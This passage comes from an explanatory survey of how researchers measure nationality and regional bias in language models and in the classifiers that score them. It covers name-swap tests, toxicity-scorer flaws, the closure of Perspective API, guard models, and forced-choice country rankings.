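For *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes started with 8,891 random English tweets. They used software to find people's names and replaced each one with a common name of the same gender from a chosen country. They made 50 random variants of each tweet per country and ran them through four popular Twitter classifiers. The table shows how the number of tweets with each label changed from the originals.

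| Names from | Positive | Anger | Hate | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −4.9% | +4.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| United Kingdom | −4.6% | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| France | −4.0% | −2.5% | +10.5% | +0.1% |
| India | −4.4% | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Morocco | −5.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

Names from every country in the published results, including the United States, made positive labels rarer. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that swapping a name makes a tweet slightly unnatural, so it is fairer to compare countries with each other than with the original tweets. The countries differ little on plain sentiment, where positive labels fell by between 4.0% for France and 6.5% for Spain. The emotion classifier reacted far more strongly to Moroccan names, which cut optimism labels by 33.2%. By contrast, names from English-speaking countries caused the largest increases in hate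 and offensiveness labels.

These are relative changes in counts, so their importance depends on how common each label was originally. The original shares can be estimated from the published changes, because a tweet that gains one label must lose another. The emotion classifier labelled about 18% of the original tweets as angry, and Moroccan names raised this to about 29%. Less than 1% of the original tweets were labelled as hate, so the 23.5% increase for British names is only about two extra tweets in a thousand.

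The hate result may also rest on very few tweets. All fifteen published changes in hate labels are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if the classifier had labelled just four of the original tweets hateful. Those four would have 200 variants per country, so one extra hate label would be a change of 0.5%. The evidence that Moroccan names triggered anger labels is much stronger than the evidence that British names triggered hate labels.

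Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Among variants of the same tweet, those that were more predictable to the underlying language model tended to get more positive scores. But the correlation was only about 0.14, so predictability accounts for about 2% of the variation. The study swapped people's names, and the word "Morocco" could have a different effect from a Moroccan name.

### Language models as classifiers

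Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the largest test of language models in this role, reported in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of 228 countries and territories into about 4,000 sentences and had 16 models label each one, in English, Russian and Chinese. The sentences covered four tasks: sentiment, diplomatic credibility, the severity of a humanitarian crisis and the seriousness of a breach of international law. In one credibility sentence, a country publishes an ambitious plan but cannot support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" whichever country the sentence names.

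Each label has a weight, which for sentiment is 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. A model that puts the probabilities at 70%, 20% and 10% gives the sentence a raw score of 2.6. The researchers then compared this with the scores for the same sentence under all the other names:

standardised score = (score with this country − average over all countries) / standard deviation over all countries

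If the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a raw score of 2.6 becomes +0.5.

Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, and countries the study classes as Global South averaged −0.053. Sweden had the highest score (0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). The pattern held across model families and in all three languages. China and Russia scored lower in their own languages than in English. The names shifted scores more in larger models, so replacing a small judge with a larger one may make the problem worse. The names had less effect on models trained to follow instructions than on those without such training.

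The gap of 0.33 is hard to translate into a regional sentiment gap, because standardising the scores removes the size of the effect. If a country's name hardly affected a sentence's score, the standard deviation might be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and a raw score of 2.51 would also become +0.5. The headline averages also combine four tasks. Only one of these is sentiment, and it varied least between countries. Most countries scored close to zero on sentiment, with exceptions such as Russia, Myanmar and North Korea. The richest countries had an advantage over the poorest in every task, but in the legal task the models' judgments were also harsher for major powers, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia.

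The test is also limited as a guide to today's LLM judges because it used single sentences written by GPT-5.1, and the newest models it tested date from April 2025. Elbouanani and colleagues found that such sentences give results similar to real text for politicians, parties, companies and news sources, but they did not check this for countries.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) found bias in less consistent directions. The researchers collected social media posts in nine Asian languages, removed a name, dish, drink, place, author or sports club from each, and labelled the sentiment by hand. They then filled each gap with 50 items from the local culture and 50 from the West (defined as Europe, the United States, Canada and Mexico). A fair classifier should make the same errors with both sets. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 tended to label posts with Western items as negative too often,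 while Qwen2.5 often labelled posts with Asian items as positive, especially in Indian languages. When the researchers repeated the test in English, Gemma's pattern stayed broadly similar, but Llama's changed in some cases, with more false positives for Asian items.

Three of the four models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, were also in the study by Elbouanani and colleagues, where models favoured the West. The difference must therefore come largely from the tests, which used different languages and markers of place. *Camellia* may also have put Western items at a disadvantage, because many of its posts, such as one about what to drink on a trip to Korea, make sense only with a local item. A Western drink makes that sentence odd, and the tweet study suggests that odd replacements lower scores.

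### The place-swap test

A researcher can find out how a scorer treats places before using it. The place-swap test scores the same text repeatedly with only the place changed, and any difference between the versions comes from the scorer. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, state the rule formally for characteristics such as gender and country of origin:

if two texts differ only in the protected characteristic, then f(text 1) = f(text 2)

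Here f is the sentiment label the scorer assigns. For regional averages, researchers should compare scores as well as labels, because a swap can lower a score without changing the label.

The test needs realistic texts, because a name may affect the score of a short sentence but not that of a long story. Asyrofi and colleagues therefore turned real reviews into templates instead of using a few handwritten sentences. They also changed all references to a person together, so replacing "Jake" with "Julia" also replaced "he" with "she". Similarly, a researcher who swaps countries must change "Norway", "Norwegians" and "Oslo" together. Otherwise the new text will contradict itself, which may affect the score.

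### Subtracting the scorer's own gap

If the test finds a difference, a researcher can try to subtract it. Suppose a classifier gives texts about region A an average score of 0.86 and texts about region B 0.78, a gap of 0.08. The researcher then writes thirty neutral sentences, such as "The train to X leaves at nine", and replaces X with each country's name. These sentences average 0.55 for region A and 0.50 for region B, so subtracting this 0.05 gap from the original one leaves 0.03.

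- Raw gap: 0.86 − 0.78 = 0.08
- Scorer's own gap on neutral sentences: 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05
- Remainder: 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03

More than half of the raw gap seems to come from the scorer. The remainder is less certain than the raw gap because it combines the errors of both measurements. If their standard errors are 0.020 and 0.015 and the errors are independent, the remainder has a standard error of √(0.020² + 0.015²) = 0.025 and a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08, so there may be no gap left. Since both measurements use the same countries, it is better to subtract country by country and then compare the regions.

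Even then, the subtraction is only approximate, because a name does not have the same effect in every text. Classifiers typically compute log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability, p. The same change in log-odds changes p less when p is near 0 or 1. Moving a neutral sentence from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to its log-odds, but adding 0.20 to the log-odds of a text that scores 0.78 raises its score only to 0.81. By this calculation, the scorer accounts for about 0.03 of the raw gap, leaving about 0.05.

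With the DistilBERT classifier, the distortion would be much greater. The difference between France and Afghanistan in the film sentence is about 4.5 in log-odds. If the name had the same effect on log-odds in a glowing text that scores 0.999 with France in it, the text would still score 0.91 with Afghanistan. The gap between the two scores would be only about 0.09, so subtracting 0.81 from it would make no sense.

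Names can also interact with the words around them. "Soldiers" may lower a score more beside "Afghanistan" than beside "Norway", and no sentence about trains would reveal this. A more reliable correction swaps the names in the generated texts themselves. For the invented regions, the averages might be:

| | Scored with names from A | Scored with names from B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about A | 0.86 | 0.83 |
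| Texts about B | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The difference of 0.05 within each column comes from the rest of the text, since the names are the same, and the difference of 0.03 within each row comes from the names. With real data, the difference may not be the same in both columns, which would show that the effect of a name depends on the text. Some swapped texts will be strange, such as a story about fjords in Chad, so a researcher should read a sample before trusting the averages.

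### What masking leaves behind

Masking replaces the place name with a neutral placeholder such as "X" before scoring, as Zhu and colleagues did with nationalities. It is simpler than estimating the scorer's bias and need not make the scorer less accurate. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names in their sentences with "X", accuracy did not change significantly. They did not report whether masking would reduce a regional gap in longer texts.

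A text with its country name masked often still shows where it is set, because cities, foods and personal names remain. "In X, Ingrid bought brown cheese near the Bergen fish market" is obviously about Norway. *Camellia* shows that such items can change a language model's sentiment label even when the text names no country. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) uses personal names in place of nationality labels to test models for nationality bias.

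Replacing every local detail with a placeholder creates a different problem. Models include more local details in texts about some countries than others, so one region's texts might end up with twelve placeholders each and another's with two, and the scorer could react to that difference. To avoid relying on a single masked version, a researcher can hide the country names first, then the cities, then the personal names and foods, and check the regional gap each time. A gap that stays the same is unlikely to depend on those markers.

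The street-scene descriptions are less exposed to this problem than texts about named countries, because the researchers told the models not to identify the exact location. Local details, such as the script on a shop sign or a type of vehicle, could still affect the scores.

### Several scorers and human readers

Using several kinds of scorer helps because they fail in different ways. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) ran swap tests on sentiment classifiers in four languages and found very different patterns of bias in different pre-trained models. If a word list, a classifier and an LLM judge all show the same regional gap, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one tool. Agreement among three LLM judges is weaker evidence because they may share a bias, as the models in the 2026 test mostly did in preferring Western countries. It is better to report each scorer's result separately, since an average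 could hide disagreement about the direction of the gap.

Human ratings provide a check that does not depend on software. Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between their automatic measures and human evaluations. This suggests that the measures work well in general, but it does not rule out regional bias. If a scorer added 0.05 to the score of every text about one region, its correlation with human ratings might hardly change, but the measured gap between that region and others would be wrong by 0.05.

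Comparing the scorer's errors in each region is more useful. For every text in a sample, the researcher subtracts the average human rating from the automatic score, then averages the differences by region. If the scorer overrates region A by 0.04 and underrates region B by 0.02, it adds 0.06 to the gap in region A's favour.

Such a check needs a large sample. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 texts per region give a margin of error of about 0.055 on the difference between two regions, which is too wide to detect most plausible biases. With 800 texts per region, the margin is about 0.02.

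Some of the readers should come from the places described, because they can recognise condescending praise or a dated stereotype that an outsider would count as positive. They may also be more protective of their country, or harder on it, than other readers. Having people from elsewhere rate the same texts would show whether this affects the ratings. Hiding the place names would reduce the effect of the outsiders' preferences, though local readers will usually recognise the place anyway.

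## What can toxicity scores say about regions?

Toxicity scores can show that a model sometimes writes abuse about a region. They show much less about how it usually writes, because nearly all ordinary chat output scores close to zero. A gap between regions therefore depends on a handful of texts. Toxicity classifiers also make more mistakes about some places and languages than about others.

### What the number means

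A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of a new version of Perspective. The model first learned to fill gaps in forum comments and web pages. It then trained on 38 million labelled records, drawn from texts that users of the service had submitted and from translations of those texts. English was heavily over-represented. For each text, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is toxic.

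The public definition of toxicity covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

A high score is also weaker evidence of toxicity than it looks, because half the texts in Jigsaw's reference collection are toxic. Suppose 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in such a collection are toxic. That score is then nine times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. In a collection where only 0.3% of texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 9 × 0.003 / 0.997 = 0.027, a probability of less than 3%. When a model rarely writes anything toxic, most of the texts a classifier flags may be false alarms.

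Long texts are also a problem because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, or about 85 English words. The score for a 500-word story therefore covers only its opening. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's published documentation does not mention this limit.

### Mean, share and worst case

Researchers summarise toxicity scores in several ways. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, made worst-case measures popular. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) and Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, define the common ones:

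- Average toxicity is the mean score of all the texts.
- Toxic fraction is the share of texts that score above a cut-off, usually 0.5.
- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among k texts from the same prompt, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k texts passes the cut-off.

These measures can rank regions differently. The table gives invented scores for five texts about each of three regions, all from one prompt.

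| Region | Scores | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.92 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.34 | 0% | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.26 | 40% | 0.60 |

Region B has the highest mean toxicity score, although none of its texts scores above the cut-off. Region C has the most texts above the cut-off, and region A has the text with the highest score.

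Worst-case measures also rise with the number of texts per prompt, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each text has a 0.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in k texts is 1 − 0.998^k. This is 1% with 5 texts, 5% with 25 and 63% with 500. *RealToxicityPrompts* used 25 texts per prompt, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* used 10, and HELM, a widely used set of model tests, used 5, so their worst-case results are not comparable.

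The same effect can distort a comparison within one study. If a model refuses half of the requests about one region and the researchers discard the refusals, fewer texts about that region remain, so an extreme one is less likely to appear and the region will look safer.

### Rare texts need large samples

When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a neutral question about each nationality, the average hate-speech score was at most 0.006 out of 1. With scores this low, two regions can look identical on toxicity even if the model treats them differently.

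*Refusal Is Not Scored*, for example, ran several tools on the same answers about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. The toxicity classifier toxic-bert flagged none of them. But on questions about feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person, one LLM judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.4 times as often as answers about Americans. For another judge, the ratio was 5.0, although that figure is very uncertain. Two more judges flagged nearly every answer, so replacing a toxicity classifier with an LLM judge does not guarantee a useful measure.

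Detecting a difference between rare events takes many texts. Suppose that 0.2% of a model's texts about one region are toxic and 0.4% of its texts about another are. For an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent texts needed per region is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- The two variances add up to 0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996 = 0.00598.
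- The squared difference is 0.002² = 0.000004.
- The result is 7.84 × 0.00598 / 0.000004, or about 11,700 texts per region.

Even then, the researcher should expect only about 23 toxic texts about one region and 47 about the other. By the same formula, detecting a gap between positive-sentiment rates of 92% and 87% takes fewer than 600 texts per region.

Smaller samples can easily mislead. If the true rates in two regions are 0.2% and 0.4%, a sample of 1,000 texts from each will contain two and four toxic texts on average, and the region with the lower rate has about a 27% chance of having at least as many as the other. Finding no toxic texts among 1,000 rules out only rates above about 0.3%.

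Differences between countries within a region increase the number of texts a study needs. If countries' toxicity rates typically lie 0.2 percentage points from their region's average, a study with 50 countries per region needs about 17,000 texts per region. With ten countries per region, no number of texts is enough, because the variation between countries is too large by itself.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. If it instead detects half of the toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones, the measured rates become about 0.4% and 0.5%, and the study needs about 70,000 texts per region. The gap can even reverse if the classifier wrongly flags harmless texts more often in one region than in the other. If it flags 0.6% of them in the first region and 0.3% in the second, the measured rates are about 0.7% and 0.5%, although the second region's true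 rate is twice the first's.

Real classifiers struggle with rare material. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets and estimated that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Neither Perspective nor GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets without flagging many that were not. But the classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, and about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A regional study could therefore use a classifier to choose texts for people to read. With 11,700 texts per region, reading the top 3.2% would mean checking about 370 for each region. The researcher would still need to read some low-scoring texts, in case the classifier misses more about one region than another.

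Researchers can also get more toxic text by trying to provoke a model. Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024), in *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 for 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups, and also looked for geographic biases. Google has since strengthened the safeguards. Such an audit shows what a model can produce when provoked, but not how often an ordinary user would see abuse about a region.

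### Polite contempt and quoted insults

Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, explains that the toxicity model scores a text by its similarity to comments people have called toxic. Such comments often contain insults or profanity, so condescending praise that contains neither can score close to zero. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that all of them had persistent problems with implicit hate speech. They also tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned certain identities, as well as replies that argued against hate.

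Quoting an insult can raise a score as much as using one. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), many of the harmless tweets with the highest hate scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". This can affect regional comparisons. An accurate account of the Rwandan genocide, for example, may quote the propaganda that preceded it. A model that writes more about atrocities in one region could therefore receive higher toxicity scores for that region, even if it condemns every atrocity it describes.

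Word lists can also mistake refusals for hurtful language. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a list of hurtful words called HurtLex flagged every refusal because its entries include "can", which the software found in "I can't". The model refused more often in the North Korean condition, so the HurtLex results appeared to show unequal treatment. The apparent gap disappeared when the researchers deleted that entry.

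### The same words in different countries

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that Perspective's errors varied by country. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" (a member of the Tamil community of southern India) a toxicity score of 0.74, but gave "You are a Californian!" only 0.17. It also missed local insults, scoring a sentence with a common Hindi insult at 0.10 and the same sentence with an English equivalent at 0.97.

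To find such errors systematically, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective rated as toxic, compared with both the country's other tweets and toxic tweets from elsewhere. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences and recorded how the scores changed.

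An inoffensive word should barely change any of the scores, and a strong insult should raise all of them. In the Indian results, words such as "Muslim", "Hindu" and "feminist" instead raised the scores of sentences in the middle of the range. Several slurs specific to one country had only a weak effect, and some had almost none.

The researchers also asked 25 people in each country to rate words for offensiveness. Indian raters found the group of words that included "Muslim" and "Hindu" no more offensive than the group that barely affected Perspective's scores. But raters in Nigeria found the corresponding group more offensive than the researchers had expected, so outsiders can misjudge which scores are errors.

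Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Some texts about India might score too high because they mention Muslims, and others too low because they contain Hindi insults that the scoring tool misses, so the average looks normal. These results are also out of date, since Ghosh and colleagues tested a version that predates the one Lees and colleagues described in 2022.

### German and other languages

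Perspective's errors also affect richer countries. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* (2024) that it rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries.

To test whether German-speaking users were simply ruder, the researchers translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity. The German versions typically scored 0.085 higher. With a cut-off of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English. Italian tweets translated in the same way showed almost no difference, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because machine translation softened the insults.

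German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored as more toxic than English summaries of the same articles. More than 10% of the German tweets received one of the same ten exact scores, which suggests a technical fault. Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause because Perspective's model is closed.

The scores in this study date from 2022 and 2023, but the lesson still applies to research that prompts a model in local languages. If the model writes about Germany in German and about Ireland in English, a gap in toxicity scores between the two countries may come entirely from the scorer. Asking for English text about both countries avoids this, although users who write in German will see different output.

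Newer tests still show large differences between languages. In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor for non-European languages, and worse for English than for several other European languages. On their earlier dataset, *HateDay*, Perspective's performance also differed between countries where people mostly tweet in English. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks hateful tweets above the rest, was 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya.

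That difference does not mean that Perspective handled Indian tweets better. A tool that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets, which was 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya. Perspective therefore did about 25 times better than chance in India and about 45 times in Kenya. Comparing two tools on the same tweets is fairer. In Nigeria, Perspective had an average precision of 8.6%, compared with 30.9% for the best open model. *NaijaHate* (2024) attributes the weakness of standard tools there to training data from the United States, which does not prepare them for Nigerian English.

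### The end of Perspective API

Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which closes on December 31, 2026. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 were about filtering training data. The other 18 were critiques.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools. Perspective was free and fast, and once major benchmarks adopted it, other researchers had a reason to keep using it even after its faults were well documented. Some developers also used it to filter toxic text out of training data, and researchers then used it to grade language models. If the filter wrongly removes what people in some region write about themselves, a model will learn less about them, and scores from the same tool won't reveal the loss.

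Jigsaw also retrained Perspective, sometimes without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged sentence openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM, which had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank, including one of OpenAI's models, which rose from 35th to 23rd.

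A toxicity gap between regions is trustworthy only if the same version of the scoring model scored the texts about both regions. If a researcher scored texts about Africa in 2020 and texts about Europe in 2023, retraining the model between those years could be enough to make the European texts look less toxic.

After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective. Repeating an older regional study with another tool could give a different result because either the language model or the scorer has changed. Researchers who kept the original texts can tell these causes apart by scoring both the old and new texts with the replacement tool. Those who still have access to Perspective can also save its scores before it closes, but Jigsaw set February 2026 as the cut-off for requesting access or a higher quota.

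Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective, including on texts from different countries where the datasets record the country. Researchers measured the sentiment gaps in GPT-2 and later models with other tools, so Perspective's closure does not affect those findings.

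### The replacements

The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a toolkit that includes toxic-bert. Researchers can keep a fixed copy, so no one can change the model without their knowledge. But it covers only seven languages. It was also trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it uses the same definition of toxicity as Perspective. Its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind it may change while its name stays the same.

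Another option is to use guard models, which are language models that check whether a prompt or an answer breaks a written safety policy. Open examples include Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The user supplies the policy, so a researcher can write one that specifically covers demeaning generalisations. The policy's wording is then part of the measurement method, so the study must publish it.

Most evidence about these models' regional errors comes from general safety tests, not tests of toxicity in texts about different countries. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on material about Southeast Asian cultures, using F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. On one set of examples written in English, the model scored 16.9 for Burmese culture and above 40 for the others. On another set, it scored 48.7 for Thailand and above 70 elsewhere. These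 examples are the weakest results, but they show that the errors can depend on the culture even when the language stays the same.

Speakers of one language can also use it differently in different places. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a Chinese word that commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts and cut the false-alarm rate by 3.7 percentage points, or 94.9%, compared with the strongest existing model, so that model must have wrongly flagged about 3.9% of harmless prompts. A false-alarm rate that high in ordinary chat output would hide a difference between 0.2% and 0.4%.

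A classifier with high overall accuracy can still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers. Each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on a standard test, yet they applied different standards to different target groups. Much of the difference in false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. An uneven set of test sentences can thus make a scorer look biased, just as an uneven set of prompts can make a language model look biased.

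Developers have begun to build guard models for particular regions. *AfriGuard* (2026) introduces small models for African languages, and *IndicGuard* (2026) describes others for Arabic and Indian languages. These models may detect local insults that a general tool misses, but toxicity rates can't be compared across regions if each region is scored by a different model, because each model has its own threshold and training data. A researcher can instead run every tool on the texts from all regions, then have local readers check the texts that any tool flags and a random sample of the rest.

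## Do rankings and forced choices show the same gaps as free text?

Rankings and forced choices usually favour the same richer countries as free text on traits such as intelligence, but the differences are much larger. On vaguer traits such as "vibes", some newer models favour poorer countries. A forced-choice question makes the model pick one option, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The model answers with a country's name, so the result does not depend on a sentiment or toxicity scorer.

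### Why force a choice?

Free text lets a model avoid comparisons. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world and got a long answer with several criteria instead of one name. The countries it listed were all high-income and mostly Western, but a sentiment score for the answer would not capture that. For their main test, they told the model "You have to pick one" and asked it to reply with only a name.

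In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when it has to compare options. They studied gender, race and religion rather than regions. They asked each question with and without a comparison. For example, they might ask whether a school should hire Mary or James, and separately whether it should hire Mary. They scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On one set of gender stereotypes, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 when it had to choose, but was 0.13 from zero when it judged each option separately. The two methods gave similar results when the question contained enough information to settle the answer.

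Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparisons expose preferences that separate questions hide. But a forced choice can also make a slight preference look like a firm one, especially at a low temperature. Kerche and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. If the model picks one word to answer, its odds at temperature T are:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a model chooses Germany over Brazil 60% of the time at temperature 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model chooses Germany 98% of the time. Kerche and colleagues found that repeating a query gave the same answer 97% of the time. This shows that the answers are reproducible, but not that the preference behind them is strong.

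### Rating places from 0 to 9.9

Ratings also allow comparisons between places, but unlike rankings and forced choices, they preserve the size of a difference. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) had five models rate 2,000 locations around the world on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and nearby places. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

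On topics with correct answers, such as rainfall and population density, the models' ratings often put the locations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of up to 0.89. The researchers also asked about residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic, and argued that on these topics a fair model should give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse. Instead, the ratings tended to be higher where more infants survive, which the researchers used as a measure of living conditions. The highest correlation was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence.

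A high rank correlation can come from tiny differences, so the researchers combined three quantities in a bias score:

bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model rates four of eight places and refuses to rate the rest. Its ratings, ordered from the place with the lowest infant survival to the place with the highest, are 4.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 6.5.

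- The middle two places are in the wrong order, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.
- The mean rating is 5.0, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so MAD = 0.75.
- The model answers half the questions, so a² = 0.25.
- The bias score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.15.

If the model had answered every question with the same pattern of ratings, the score would be 0.60. The researchers squared the answer rate to reward refusals. This made little difference for most models, which almost always answered, but Mixtral 8x7B gave only 67% of the requested ratings of intelligence. Its score was 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.67² = 0.19, and would have been 0.42 without refusals.

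Averaged over the five sensitive topics, the score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2 70B. The score depends on using infant survival as the reference measure. A model that rated some poor regions very high and others very low could score close to zero.

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings also show how a forced choice can mislead. Its intelligence ratings were almost constant, with a correlation of only 0.22. More precise ratings, calculated from the probabilities behind each answer, raised the correlation to 0.59, but they differed from their mean by only 0.07 points on average. Forced choices between the same places could turn these tiny differences into a clear world ranking.

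### Twenty million comparisons

Kerche and colleagues ranked places by asking GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of them, using 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025. They wrote 311 questions, such as "Where are people more beautiful?" and "Which country is safer?", and applied them to countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. For the 197 countries, each question took 38,612 queries (197 × 196), because the researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order.

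A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither country's score changed. Scores could range from −196 to 196. This rule prevents a tendency to choose the first option from deciding the ranking, but a score near zero can mean either that the country won as often as it lost or that the model kept changing its answer.

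Zook's university, the University of Kentucky, reports that the model tended to choose higher-income regions as smarter, happier and more innovative. Most African countries were in the lowest group for "smarter", and Chad came last. Some rankings did not follow wealth. Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica for "better vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked highly for music.

The researchers explain these patterns with five overlapping types of bias:

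- Availability bias comes from having more text, especially in English, about some places. The researchers use it to explain why France ranks first for bread and Sub-Saharan Africa ranks low.
- Pattern bias comes from how often a place's name appears near words such as "smart".
- Averaging bias reduces varied sources to one familiar idea, such as Persian poetry.
- Trope bias repeats common stereotypes, such as the relaxed life in Costa Rica.
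- Proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something countable, such as venture capital for "entrepreneurial spirit".

Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive, so these explanations are suggestions rather than measured causes. More than one type could explain the same map, and the researchers did not test how the rankings correlate with outside statistics. They also acknowledge that forced choices suppress nuance, that they used only English prompts and that model updates may change the rankings.

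The model's choices were sometimes inconsistent. It could choose country A over B and B over C, but not A over C. Adding up points still gives every country a rank, which hides these inconsistencies. GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o made different choices only 3% of the time, but they were compared on just one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Models may differ more on vaguer questions.

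### Rankings on a word that means nothing

*Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) used the same method to rank European cities with four open models, including Gemma 3 and one from Mistral. All four put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top for intelligence and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. Correlations between the models' rankings ran from 0.47 to 0.77.

Kayser-Bril then asked for the "most stupid" cities. A model that ranks cities consistently by intelligence should roughly reverse its ranking, but only Gemma 3 did. All four models also ranked the cities on "applestogliggogistest", a word with no meaning. Two of them seemed to put Stockholm or Vienna at the top of almost any list.

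For those two models, the intelligence ranking may reflect a general tendency to choose certain names more than any association between those names and intelligence. Asking about a nonsense word is an easy control for other studies to adopt. Asking about opposites also helps. Kerche and colleagues report that their pattern for neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro held for negative words such as "more ugly", so their model's choices probably did depend on the question.

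The surrounding task can also change a ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeated a small part of the GPT-4o-mini study with five other models, 15 countries and six traits. It asked each question both on its own and as part of a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to rank Global South countries higher on four subjective traits (vibes, beauty, cool people and interesting culture). In this study, the Global South includes China and Saudi Arabia as well as countries such as Kenya and Peru.

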